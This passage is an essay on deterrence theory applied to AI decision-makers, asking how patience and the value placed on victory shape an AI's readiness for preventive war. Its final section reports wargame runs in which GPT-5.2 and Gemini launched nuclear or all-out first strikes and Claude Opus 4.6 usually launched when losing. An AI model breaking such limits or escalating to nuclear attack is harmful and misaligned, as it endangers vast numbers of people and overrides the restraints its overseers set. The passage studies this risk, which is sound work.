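The threat of heavy retaliation removes most of the temptation to exploit a decisive advantage, which supports Fearon's emphasis on forces that can survive an attack. The threat works only if the decision-maker gives full weight to the losses retaliation would cause, and an AI with badly written instructions might not.

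Patience supports restraint only up to a point. A decision-maker that cares more about the distant future gives less weight to the immediate gain from a breach, but it also values a lasting victory more. In this example, no decision-maker, however patient, holds back once its chance of winning exceeds one third. For a side in decline, patience makes war more likely. In the example of the shared territory, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by 16 points. If B were extremely patient, a fall of just over 11 points would be enough, because B would give more weight to the later losses from its weaker position. An AI that looked further ahead than a president facing an election could therefore be more willing to start a preventive war.

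How much the AI values victory is the factor designers can most easily influence. People with limited aims may see little benefit in total victory, and a government could give its AI the same preference. It could also instruct the AI to place no value on a victory won by breaking a particular limit, while leaving it free to win by other means. The enemy would have to believe that these instructions were real and that nobody would change them when an opening appeared.

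Current models respond differently to an overwhelming lead. In the English runs of Touchent's contest, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack even when its side was certain to win, while Claude Opus 4.6 held back whenever its side was ahead. In Payne's tournament, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out attack to try to strike first.

Even Opus usually launched when its side was losing badly. A model that does not exploit a lead may still break a limit to escape defeat. A rival's growing lead can make defeat look certain long before it happens.
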